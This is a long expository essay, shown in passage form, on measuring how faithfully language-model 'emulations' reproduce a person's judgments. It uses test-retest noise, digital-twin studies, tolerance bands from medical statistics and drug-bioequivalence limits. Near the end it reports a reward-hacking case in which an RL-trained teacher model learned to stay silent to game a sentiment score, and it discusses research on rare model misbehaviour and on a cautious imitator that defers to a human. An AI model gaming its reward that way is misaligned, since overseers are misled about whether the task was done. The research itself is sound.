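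Steadiness also makes simulated answers vary less as a group. People's recorded answers contain noise, which spreads them out, so a set of perfect central answers would vary less than the recorded ones. With a reliability of 0.76, it would have √0.76, or 87 percent, of the recorded spread. The best prompted simulation's answers to ordered questions also had 87 percent of the participants' spread. That match may be a coincidence, since the simulation was far from perfect, but this amount of narrowing is not evidence of a fault. Researchers often list narrow variation among the faults of simulations, and it can be one. The demographic simulation, at 70 percent, was clearly too uniform.

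### Digital twins with and without a retest

Researchers can't always run such checks, because many data sets on individuals are private or include no retest. Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500 to fill that gap. Over three waves, they asked 2,058 US adults 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. In a fourth wave, two to four weeks after the first answers, participants repeated 88 of the questions, grouped into 17 tasks. Most of the tasks were classic experiments on biased judgment, and one asked whether people would buy various products at given prices. A "digital twin" is a language model that predicts a person's answers to these 88 questions from their other answers.

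Two later studies used the same material. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six newer or different models on the 17 tasks. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the original participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job.

| Study | What the twins predicted | Twins' score (percent) | Main benchmark (percent) |
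|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | 17 repeated tasks | 71.7 | People's own retest: 81.7 |
| Zhang and Ma | The same 17 tasks, with six models | 67.8 to 72.0 | The earlier twins: 71.7 |
| Peng and colleagues | Outcomes of 19 new studies | 74.8 | Simulations from demographics alone: 74.6 |

The scores in this table are not comparable with those for the GSS, because a near miss earns partial credit. Answers to yes/no questions are simply right or wrong, but on a scale the score is 1 minus the difference between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. Someone who answers 5 and later 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83 percent. If people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale, random answers would score 67 percent and always choosing the middle would score 75 percent.

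Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives 88 percent, the ratio that Peng and colleagues quote for the first twins. As with the economic games, though, a perfect fixed-answer twin could score higher than the retest. Its error would be at least half the retest's, so it would score between 81.7 and about 91 percent. The twins' score was between 79 and 88 percent of a perfect twin's.

For the new outcomes, Peng and colleagues compared their simulations with simpler ones instead of with a retest. A model with no information about the person scored 73.4 percent, and random answers scored 62.9. Giving the model the person's answers to 500 questions therefore added 1.4 points. This comparison is a useful check on the 88 percent. A simulation can come close to a person's retest score because it uses information about that person, or because most people answer much alike and the scoring is lenient. Comparing it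 with a generic simulation distinguishes these explanations, which a retest alone can't do.

Without a retest, it is hard to say how much of the remaining error came from the twins. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged only 0.20. Noise in the human answers must explain some of the shortfall, but it can't explain most of it. A perfect twin would reach only 0.20 if people's reliability were 0.04, which would make their answers almost pure noise.

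A better explanation is that the 500 answers contain little information about the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, and its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. In the GSS study, by contrast, the model had access to a participant's answers to closely related questions. A simulation's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how closely the test relates to what its builders already know about the person.

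Zhang and Ma likewise found correlations mostly below 0.30 for individual questions, and about half of the tasks were indistinguishable from random answering by that measure. The twins' answers were also too high for people who had answered low and too low for people who had answered high. But noise alone produces some of this pattern. A person who gives an unusually high answer is often above their own central answer that day, so even a perfect twin that always gave the central answer would often answer lower. If people's reliability were 0.70, the perfect twin's error would fall by 0.30 points for every extra point in the person's answer. Only a steeper slope would show a fault in the twin, and measuring the difference requires a retest.

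Other errors clearly came from the models, when twins gave consistent, correct answers that most of the people they represented did not give. One task tests whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimate of how many countries there are in Africa. Of the twins built on the model Qwen 2.5 Max, 99.95 percent gave the correct figure of 54, regardless of whom they represented. In another task, all six models always chose the option most likely to win, which only 30 percent of people did.

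### A model's variation between runs

Language models' answers also vary when they are asked the same thing twice, and this variation may seem like a substitute for a person's occasion noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this variation in models that were not imitating anyone. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two AI-written responses is better. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, make 29 such comparisons 50 times each.

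On average, 13.6 percent of a model's verdicts differed from its own most frequent verdict on the same pair. The inconsistency was concentrated in a minority of the pairs. On 8 of the 29, each model differed from its most frequent verdict more than 20 percent of the time, and in the worst case it did so 56 percent of the time, which is possible because ties were allowed. Like the pathologists and fingerprint examiners, the models were consistent on some cases and close to guessing on others. Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons may be more consistent.

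That resemblance is superficial, because much of the models' variation depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's partly random choice of each word. When Yagubyan set the temperature to zero, the average rate of minority verdicts fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for one model and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first, so some of the apparent randomness was order bias.

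None of these influences depends on whether a particular person slept badly or had just read a harsh review. A builder could adjust the temperature until a simulation repeated its answers exactly as often as the person does, but the simulation's answers might still vary on different questions from the person's. Suppose a person always answers one question the same way and picks at random between two answers on another, while the simulation does the reverse. Both have an average retest agreement of 75 percent, but they match each other only half the time on each question. A true sampling emulation would match the person 75 percent of the time on average.

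A model's answers may also vary between runs because it lacks information about what the person thinks. If 7 runs out of 10 produce a yes, the person might say yes on 7 occasions out of 10, or might always say no and never have mentioned the subject. Park and colleagues had their simulations of 200 participants assign a probability to each possible answer. The probabilities were well calibrated, so answers given 70 percent, for example, were right about 70 percent of the time. But calibration against one recorded answer doesn't separate the model's missing information from the participant's inconsistency. Drawing answers at random from those probabilities would generally make the simulated person more erratic than the real one. A builder who wants an emulation that samples its answers needs the person's own repeated answers to learn where that person wavers.

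### Survey respondents and researchers

All of these studies surveyed members of the public, and none selected them for research expertise. Most of the questions were about the participants themselves or their opinions. A long interview about someone's life is a natural source for such answers, but a much less obvious one for what a mathematician would say about a gap in a proof.

A simulation that knows how many countries there are in Africa fails as a copy of someone who doesn't, but few people would mind if an emulated researcher avoided a factual mistake. They would object if it gave the model's usual opinion on an open question where the researcher holds a different one. The GSS figures are only somewhat reassuring on this point, because the best prompted simulation fell further short of the retest on social and moral attitudes than on facts.

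The 79.5 percent can't serve as a researcher's retest figure either, because self-agreement varies with the cases and the answer format, as it did among the pathologists. Anyone who emulates a scholar needs that scholar's repeated answers to the kind of question the emulation will have to answer.

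## Turning a person's own spread into a tolerance band

If a scholar answers the same question more than once, we can calculate a tolerance band, which covers any difference from a recorded answer that is no larger than the differences among the scholar's own answers. Medical statisticians worked out the arithmetic for measuring instruments, because repeated readings from the same patient also vary.

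### Calculating the band

Suppose a person has answered *n* cases twice each, and *d* is the difference between the two answers to a case. The estimated within-person standard deviation is

*s* = √(sum of *d*² / 2*n*)

The 2 is there because both answers in a pair contain noise. Squaring the differences stops rises and falls from cancelling out. In an example from *Assessing test-retest reliability of psychological measures*, 34 people rated pizza twice on a scale from 0 to 20. The differences ranged from −4.75 to 8.85 points but averaged only 0.71.

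Multiplying *s* by 2.77 gives the repeatability coefficient. Two of the person's answers to the same case should differ by less than this about 95 percent of the time. Bland (1996), in *Statistics Notes*, calculated it from four readings from each of 20 schoolchildren on a meter that measures how fast a person can breathe out. The first child scored 190, 220, 200 and 200 litres a minute. For the whole group, *s* was 21.5 and the repeatability coefficient was 60.

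Bland explains in *What is the origin of the formula for repeatablity?* that the 2.77 is 1.96 × √2. The difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, and 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

The tolerance band is therefore the recorded answer plus or minus 2.77*s*. One answer outside the band is weak evidence that an emulation differs from the person, since 5 percent of the person's own repeat answers would fall outside it. If the person answered 42 cases again, about two answers would miss the band by chance, and six or more would miss less than 2 percent of the time. An emulation that missed on ten of the 42 would clearly differ from the person.

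This band suits a sampling emulation, whose answers are as noisy as the person's. A fixed-answer emulation adds no noise of its own, so a perfect one would stay inside the band 99.4 percent of the time. A multiplier of 1.96 would hold it to the same 95 percent standard. Averaging several recorded answers to each case narrows the band further. The table gives the multiple of *s* that a perfect emulation would stay within 95 percent of the time.

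| Recorded answers averaged per case | Sampling emulation | Fixed-answer emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 0.98 |

The width of the band depends on the person, the number of recorded answers and the type of emulation. For a fixed-answer emulation, the band is half as wide with four recorded answers as with one.

### A band for the software consultants

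A single value of *s* makes sense only if a person's answers scatter about equally in every case. Many quantities don't behave this way. Bland's lecture *Measurement in Health and Disease* (2008) gives the example of cotinine, a chemical in saliva that indicates exposure to tobacco smoke. Two measurements from the same child differed more when the child's level was higher.

The software consultants' estimates have the same problem. Their percentage differences were about as large for long tasks as for short ones, so their differences in hours were much larger for long tasks. If we apply the formula to the hours anyway, the 42 pairs give a band of plus or minus 19 hours. An estimate of 20 hours would then fall within the band for a task the consultant had estimated at two hours. One consultant's change from 80 hours to 30 accounts for 63 percent of the sum of squared differences.

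The remedy is to take logarithms before subtracting. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) recommend only this transformation, because the difference between two logarithms converts back into a ratio. The calculation below for consultant 4 uses natural logarithms of the estimates that Grimstad and Jørgensen published.

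| Task | First estimate (hours) | Second estimate (hours) | Difference in logarithms | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7 | −0.07 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | −0.56 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.5 | −0.24 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares sum to about 0.89. Dividing by 12 (twice the number of pairs) and taking the square root gives *s* = 0.27. Multiplying by 2.77 gives 0.75, and e^0.75 is about 2.1. The band for consultant 4 is therefore a factor of 2.1 in either direction, so for a recorded estimate of 7 hours it runs from about 3.3 to 15 hours.

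For all 42 pairs, the squares sum to 14.89, so *s* = √(14.89/84) = 0.42 and the band is a factor of 3.2. The largest change any consultant made, from 8 hours to 25, was a factor of 3.1.

Bland and Altman add that the average difference between first and second measurements should be close to zero. The consultants meet this condition, since their estimates rose about as often as they fell.

A band based on six pairs is very uncertain. If the differences are normally distributed, the sum of squares divided by twice the true variance follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are pairs. That gives these 95 percent intervals:

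| Consultant | Band (factor either way) | 95 percent interval for the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 to 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.3 to 18 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 22 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 to 5.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 22 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 to 21 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1.7 to 6.3 |
| All seven | 3.2 | 2.6 to 4.4 |

Consultant 4's true band could be anywhere from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 5.3. At 1.6, an emulation that was off by a factor of 2 would be clearly unlike the person, while at 5.3 almost any emulation would fall within the band. With 50 pairs instead of six, the interval around 2.1 would run from about 1.9 to 2.6.

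The last row is much more precise, but it assumes that all seven consultants are equally noisy. The data are consistent with this. By Bartlett's test, a standard comparison of variances, equally noisy people would produce differences at least this large slightly more than half the time. But with only six pairs per person, the test would also miss quite large differences. Bland's lecture includes two medical students who each blew into a meter 20 times, with standard deviations of 14.3 and 5.7 litres a minute. A shared band would be too narrow for one and too wide for the other. Someone with only a few repeated answers from a researcher could start with a band based on similar researchers, but a band for one person's inconsistency eventually requires dozens of that person's own repeats.

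### When the answers are categories

A verdict such as "accept" or "reject" has no distance from another verdict, so the comparison has to use rates of disagreement:

excess disagreement = how often the emulation differs from the person − how often the person differs from themselves

If the person has judged each case twice, the first rate is the average of the emulation's disagreement with each set of verdicts. A sampling emulation that reproduced the person perfectly would have an expected excess of zero. As with the numerical band, a fixed-answer emulation has an advantage, and going through the cases one at a time shows where it comes from. When there are only two possible verdicts, each case makes one of three contributions to the total:

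- 0 if the person gave the same verdict twice and the emulation agrees
- +1 if the person gave the same verdict twice and the emulation disagrees
- −½ if the person gave both verdicts, because the emulation must match one of them

Suppose a researcher judges 100 proposals twice and gives the same verdict both times on 80. An emulation that contradicts the researcher on 10 of those 80 has an excess of 10 − (½ × 20) = 0. Overall, it disagrees with the researcher no more than the researcher's two sets of verdicts disagree with each other, because the 20 proposals on which the researcher changed verdict offset the 10 contradictions on proposals where the researcher was consistent. Anyone using this test should therefore report those 10 contradictions separately.

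Even then, not all of those contradictions are the emulation's mistakes. The researcher described earlier decides 36 proposals out of 100 as if by coin toss. The researcher's two verdicts would match by luck on about 18 of the 36, and a perfect emulation would contradict about 9 of those 18. A third verdict on the contradicted proposals would help separate the researcher's settled opinions from lucky repeats.

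The emulation and the person should also be compared on similar cases. Pathologists contradicted their own earlier reading on 33 percent of skin slides overall, but on only 17 percent of the slides they had first called thicker invasive melanoma. Under a single allowance of 33 percent, an emulation could disagree with a pathologist about those melanomas twice as often as pathologists disagree with themselves, and still pass if it disagreed less often than they do on harder slides.

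Estimating disagreement rates also takes many cases. In the example of 100 proposals, the 95 percent interval for the excess is about 8 percentage points either way. Even if the observed excess were zero, the emulation could still disagree with the researcher 8 points more often than the researcher disagrees with themselves.

### Individual equivalence and interchangeability

Replacing a person's judgment with an emulation's involves the same choice as replacing one measuring device with another. The new device is individually equivalent to the old one if switching devices changes an individual's reading by little more than repeating the measurement on the old device would.

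Bland and Altman's 1986 paper shows how such a comparison works. Seventeen of Bland's colleagues and relatives blew twice into a large meter and twice into a smaller, portable one. The portable meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the large one or 76 above it, a disagreement Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. They point out that when an old method's readings vary, even a perfect new method will not fully agree with it.

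Differences between repeat readings of the same person had a standard deviation of 21.6 litres a minute on the large meter and 28.2 on the portable one. If this noise were the only source of disagreement, differences between the two meters would have a standard deviation of √(21.6²/2 + 28.2²/2), or about 25. The actual figure was 38.8, so noise accounts for only about 42 percent of the variance. The rest comes from lasting differences in how the two meters respond to particular people. The average difference between the meters was only 2.1 litres a minute, so it would not have revealed the problem.

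Barnhart and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a coefficient of individual agreement. When one method is the reference, the coefficient is the mean squared difference between two readings by the reference, divided by the mean squared difference between the reference and the new method. A value of 1 means that switching methods adds no disagreement beyond what comes from repeating the reference. With the large meter as the reference, the coefficient is about 0.31.

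Obuchowski developed a related test for diagnostic imaging, where the answers are often categories. A new imaging method is interchangeable with an old one if two readers disagree about a patient hardly more often when one reader uses the new method than when both use the old one. The investigator chooses in advance how much extra disagreement is acceptable, then tests whether the excess is below that margin. For an emulation, the old method would be the person answering again, and the excess would be the one calculated above for the proposals.

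Repeated measurements can also show that two readers differ less than they seem to. In *Inter- and intra-reader reproducibility of shear wave elastography measurements*, two readers used ultrasound to measure the stiffness of lumps in soft tissue, five times per lump. Most of their disagreement came from variation among each reader's own measurements. Averaging the five measurements narrowed the gap, but one reader's figure for the speed of shear waves (vibrations that travel faster through stiffer tissue) in one direction could still be 26 percent below or 35 percent above the other's.

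The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar comparison for some laboratory tests of generic drugs. A draft guidance, FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), compares the difference between the generic and the original with the difference between two samples of the original:

difference ratio = √(mean squared difference, generic and original / mean squared difference, original and original)

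The FDA derived its limit for these tests by assuming a maximum ratio of 1.25. The two lung meters have a ratio of about 1.8, so they would fail.

The same limit would be too loose for a fixed-answer emulation, whose ratio is 0.71 when it is perfect. Such an emulation could miss every central answer by 1.46 within-person standard deviations before its ratio reached 1.25. A fairer limit would be 0.88, which is 25 percent above its perfect score and allows a typical miss of 0.75 standard deviations. For the average software consultant, that is a miss by a factor of about 1.4.

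The FDA's 2001 guidance also introduced a criterion called individual bioequivalence, which compared the variability of the two drugs as well as their averages. By 2022, regulators were not using it.

### How drug regulators scale their limits

These comparisons measure disagreement but don't determine how much of it is acceptable. Bland and Altman call that "a question of judgment" about the consequences. They suggest that a difference of 10 litres a minute between two lung meters would not affect a patient's treatment, whereas a difference of 100 would probably be unsatisfactory. The large meter's own repeatability coefficient was 43 litres a minute, so two of its readings on the same person would not reliably fall within 10 litres a minute of each other.

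Drug regulators, by contrast, sometimes accept a larger difference when variability within one patient is higher. This is the closest precedent for a tolerance band, and regulators attach several conditions to it.

A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually gives volunteers the generic and the original on separate occasions and measures the drug in their blood, mainly its peak concentration and total exposure over time. For each measure, the company uses logarithms to calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, with a 90 percent confidence interval. Normally, the whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. The FDA's draft describes these limits as a clinical judgment about which products to keep off the market.

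The burden of proof is on the company. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because that often happens in small or careless studies. Likewise, a builder who tests an emulation on too few questions should not count the resulting uncertainty as evidence that it matches the person.

This rule is hard to meet for drugs whose concentration varies widely within one patient. Suppose 24 volunteers take each version once, and the variability within a volunteer is 50 percent. Even if the observed averages are identical, the confidence interval will run from about 79 to 126 percent, so the generic will fail. The company could recruit more volunteers to narrow the interval, but in a small study even the original drug would have trouble passing when compared with itself.

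For drugs with within-patient variability above 30 percent, the European Medicines Agency, or EMA, therefore allows wider limits for peak concentration:

limits = exp(±0.760 × *s*)

Here *s* is the within-patient standard deviation of the original drug's log concentration. The company must estimate it by giving the original to the same volunteers more than once. The limits stop widening when variability reaches 50 percent.

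The FDA's 2022 draft sets the threshold at *s* = 0.294, which is almost the same point. Above it, the criterion is

(difference in average logarithms)² / *s*² < (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²

This is equivalent to limits of exp(±0.893 × *s*). The rule applies to total exposure as well as peak concentration, and the draft gives no cap. The table compares the two sets of limits.

| Within-patient variability (percent) | European limits for peak concentration (percent) | Limits implied by the US draft (percent) |
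|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80.0 to 125.0 | 80.0 to 125.0 |
| 40 | 74.6 to 134.0 | 70.9 to 141.0 |
| 50 | 69.8 to 143.2 | 65.6 to 152.4 |
| 60 | 69.8 to 143.2 | 61.0 to 164.0 |

The FDA's final guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), also covers highly variable drugs. An international working group is trying to agree on a common approach. The group expected to have a draft in June 2027, according to Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025) in *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline*.

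Both regulators also require the observed ratio of the averages to lie between 80 and 125 percent, however much variability widens the scaled limits. *On the leveling-off properties of the new bioequivalence limits* (2011) explains that the European constraint is meant to avoid accepting two products that may differ significantly. In a large enough study with 60 percent variability, the US scaled limits alone would allow a generic that delivered 50 percent more of the drug on average. Unlike a patient's ordinary fluctuations, which go both ways, this difference would be present with every dose.

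The European cap guards against a similar problem. Without it, the formula would give limits of 53 to 188 percent for a drug with 100 percent variability, so the most variable originals could have the least similar generics. The EMA also does not accept variability alone as a reason for wider limits. It does not widen them at all for total exposure, and for peak concentration it requires a clinical reason to think that a larger difference would be harmless.

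Regulators are stricter when small differences in dose can cause harm. For such drugs, the EMA narrows the limits for total exposure to between 90.00 and 111.11 percent. The FDA's draft requires a generic to pass both the ordinary test and a scaled one, and to be not much more variable within a patient than the original. The equivalent for an emulated researcher would be a narrower band on questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the researcher is noisy on them.

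Under the European conditions, a company must ask for the wider limits before the study begins and show that outliers did not cause the high variability. An emulation's builders have a similar incentive to find that the person is inconsistent. When there are few repeats, a single one can noticeably change the band. Dropping the task that consultant 4 estimated at 2 hours and then at 4 hours would shrink that consultant's band from a factor of 2.1 to 1.75. A rushed or distracted retest would widen the band for every question.

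The drug limits apply to an average difference and the repeatability coefficient to single differences, which is why the European multiplier is 0.76 rather than the coefficient's 2.77. Both limits can apply to an emulation. Across all seven software consultants, *s* = 0.42 corresponds to variability of 44 percent, which counts as highly variable. Under the European formula, the confidence interval for the average ratio of the emulation's estimates to the consultant's would have to lie between 73 and 138 percent, and the observed average ratio between 80 and 125 percent. Single estimates could still differ by a factor of 3.2. Consultant 4's variability is 28 percent, just too low to qualify for the wider limits, but with only six pairs the true figure could be from 18 to 66 percent.

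## What a tolerance band fails to catch

The argument for using a tolerance band as the standard for an emulation is short:

1. If we rely on a researcher, we would accept the answer that the researcher would give to the same question on another day.
2. An emulated answer that differs from the recorded one by no more than the researcher's own repeat answers do is equally acceptable.
3. So an emulation that stays within the band is close enough, and nobody needs it to be closer.

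Premise 1 is reasonable for anyone who already relies on the researcher, since they never know which day's answer they are getting. Premise 2 is plausible for a single answer, but the conclusion is about an emulation that will give many. Answers that are each acceptable can still form an unacceptable pattern, just as a coin that always lands heads is unfair even though no single toss looks wrong.

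We tolerate a researcher's inconsistency partly because it is small, but also because it goes in both directions and rarely produces an answer that no competent person would give. An emulation can stay within the band almost as often as the researcher does, yet deviate mostly in one direction and sometimes give answers that no competent person would.

### Small errors that recur

Suppose an emulation has the same noise as the person, with standard deviation σ, but all its answers are half a standard deviation too high. An emulation of the average software consultant would then overestimate every task by about 23 percent.

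The difference between an emulated answer and a recorded one then averages 0.5σ and has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. The 95 percent band is ±2.77σ.

- To fall above the band, a difference must be (2.77 − 0.5)/1.41 = 1.61 standard deviations above its average, which happens 5.4 percent of the time.
- To fall below it, a difference must be (2.77 + 0.5)/1.41 = 2.31 standard deviations below its average, which happens 1.0 percent of the time.

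The band excludes 6.4 percent of the emulation's answers and 5 percent of the person's own, so a single case provides almost no evidence of a difference between the two.

Averaging the differences over many cases works much better. The average of *n* differences has a standard error of 1.41σ/√*n*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the deviation at the usual 5 percent significance level, the deviation must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.5σ equal to 2.80 × 1.41σ/√*n* gives

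*n* = 2 × 2.80² / 0.5² ≈ 63

The table compares this method with counting the answers that fall outside the band. It assumes that the deviation is the same in every case and that the investigator knows σ.

| Systematic deviation | Answers outside the band (percent) | Cases needed if we average the differences | Cases needed if we count answers outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 5.4 | 252 | about 30,000 |
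| 0.5σ | 6.4 | 63 | about 1,900 |
| 1σ | 11 | 16 | about 140 |
| 2σ | 29 | 4 | about 11 |

An emulation that is always two standard deviations too high still gives 71 percent of its answers within the band. The data are usually sufficient to find this error, but checking only whether each difference falls within the band discards most of the information.

### A hundred judgments in one decision

Suppose a funder will support a research programme if its 100 proposed experiments have, on average, at least a 50 percent chance of working. A researcher's repeated estimates of each chance vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the researcher's central answers average 47 percent. An emulation has the same noise, but its central answer for every experiment is 5 points higher than the researcher's.

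When the researcher's central answer for an experiment is 47 percent, 38 percent of the researcher's estimates would be 50 or higher, compared with 58 percent of the emulation's. If the noise in each estimate is independent, averaging 100 estimates widens this moderate gap by reducing the standard deviation from 10 points to 1. The researcher's average would then reach 50 about once in 700 attempts, while the emulation's would reach it 98 percent of the time. The emulation would therefore almost always approve a programme that the researcher would almost always reject, even though about 94 percent of its individual estimates fall within the band.

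Premise 1 gives no reason to accept this. If the researcher made all 100 estimates again, the new average would be within 2.8 points of the old one 95 percent of the time. The emulation's average would be that close only 6 percent of the time. A band could still work here, but only if it applied to the decision rather than to each estimate.

A real researcher's noise may not average out as well, because a passing mood can affect a whole batch of estimates. This may partly explain why the software consultants' totals were not much steadier than their single estimates, though a few long tasks also strongly influenced the totals. The more of a researcher's noise is shared across estimates, the less steady the researcher's own average is, and the less unusual a 5-point deviation is.

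### Errors shared by every copy

An emulation can run as many copies at once, and every copy has the same systematic deviation. If *k* copies answer the same question and someone averages their answers, the typical distance from the person's central answer is

√(σ²/*k* + deviation²)

With 100 copies and a deviation of 0.5σ, the distance is 0.51σ, almost all of it due to the deviation. If the 100 systems instead had independent deviations of the same typical size, the distance would be only 0.11σ.

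"Algorithmic monoculture" is the use of one algorithm for every decision of a certain type. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the concern about it in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the concern as being that institutions using the same model make the same errors, and so lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines how much trying again helps when every agent relies on a shared model. Rerunning the model with fresh randomness can help if randomness caused the mistake, but when agents' errors are correlated, all of them may reject the same person. Copies that share a systematic deviation have correlated errors of this kind.

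Emulating ten researchers instead of one may not avoid this problem, because emulations built on the same language model may all deviate in the same direction. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated individuals drift towards the underlying model's usual answers and rely too much on demographic shortcuts. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the digital twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of 164 outcomes. Some of this narrowing would occur even in perfect twins that left out people's noise, but a pull towards the model's usual answers would be an error that all ten emulations shared.

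Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt some common objections to monoculture, such as the claim that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. But they agree that several algorithms provide more information than a single one that is only as good as each of them. An emulation of an outstanding researcher might be better than the alternatives, so copying it could still be worthwhile. Even then, a hundred perfect copies would repeat the researcher's lasting mistakes, and they might replace the colleagues who would have noticed them.

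A shared error does have the advantage that the builders need to find it only once. If they learn that the emulation's answers are always 5 points too high, they can subtract 5 from every copy's answers.

### Rare answers

Suppose an emulation copies a researcher perfectly except that one answer in 100 is wildly wrong, such as advice to skip a safety check. About 6 percent of its answers will fall outside the band, nearly the same share as for the emulation that is always half a standard deviation too high. Counting the answers outside the band therefore doesn't distinguish a slight, constant bias from an occasional disastrous error.

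Detecting rare disasters takes many trials. If a disastrous answer has probability *p* each time, the chance of not seeing one in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. So 25 trials without a disastrous answer are still compatible with a rate of about 12 percent, and ruling out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300. (The hail forecasters and fingerprint examiners each repeated 25 cases.) *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, which concerns side effects in early trials of treatments, recommends a formula that allows other levels of confidence. For 99 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, 459 trials are needed.

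An emulation can answer 300 questions in an afternoon, but the researcher it emulates can't. Its builders may therefore know how often it gives a certain kind of answer without knowing whether the researcher ever would.

Even 300 trials are too few to catch rare faults in a widely used emulation. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would probably not appear in the test, but would appear about 100 times in a million answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict some of these faults. A language model has some probability of misbehaving in response to a prompt even if it has not yet done so. The researchers measured this probability for a small set of prompts, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to estimate the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86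 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Much rarer outputs are harder to study. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) note that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because neither event will turn up. Of the alternatives they tried, the best was to search for inputs that trigger the output and then correct the estimate for having searched. They tested it only on models with at most four layers, and the rare output was always a single token, meaning a word or part of one. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) present a newer method that often does better, but they also tested only small models. None of these methods can be used on the researcher, because they require either access to internal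 workings or huge numbers of answers.

Rare answers become more important when someone selects among an emulation's outputs. If a laboratory asks for 1,000 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, a kind of answer that occurs once in 300 times has a 96 percent chance of being among the candidates. If the scoring method gives that kind of answer high scores, the laboratory will usually keep it.

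Further training can have the same effect. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited how far the teacher's behaviour could depart from the original model's over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, the student then said nothing either, and the scoring software counted the silence as neutral. The tighter of their two limits allowed training to favour behaviour that the original model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often.

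### A guarantee about unlikely events

If a researcher would never give a certain dangerous answer and an emulation gives it 1 percent of the time, the two can still agree almost perfectly on average. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a different kind of guarantee. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator chooses each action as follows:

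1. It starts with a collection of possible models of the person, each of which gives a probability for every action the person might take. It updates its confidence in each model as it observes the person.
2. It keeps the models that are still plausible, using a threshold called α.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
4. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose.

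In the paper's invented example, the person works for a travel agency and chooses the features of restaurants for three fussy clients. At one point, the plausible models gave probabilities between 11 and 44 percent for one choice, so the imitator used 11 percent. In 20 simulations of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left.

The models allow for an inconsistent person because they predict probabilities rather than fixed answers. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't be higher than the person's own. So when the imitator acts without asking, it never does something the person would never do. If we include the times when it asks the person, no action is more than twice as likely at any step as it would be with the person alone.

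These factors multiply over a long series of actions, so the guarantee about whole events is much weaker. The upper limit on an event's probability falls toward zero extremely slowly as the person's own probability of causing the event falls. In the restaurant example, if all the models start out equally plausible, the formula gives a useful limit only for events that the person would cause with a probability below 1 in 10^(10¹⁹). The simulated imitator did far better. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the paper, Cohen wrote that he and his co-authors thought they could make the limits much tighter.

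The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The correct model of the person must be in the collection. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic in many settings.
- The builders must set α well below the initial probability of the correct model, which they can only estimate.
- The person must remain available. The imitator asks less and less often, but there is no fixed point at which it stops.
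- Neither the person nor anyone else may react to whether the person or the imitator chose an action. A journal that treated machine-written reviews differently would violate this condition.

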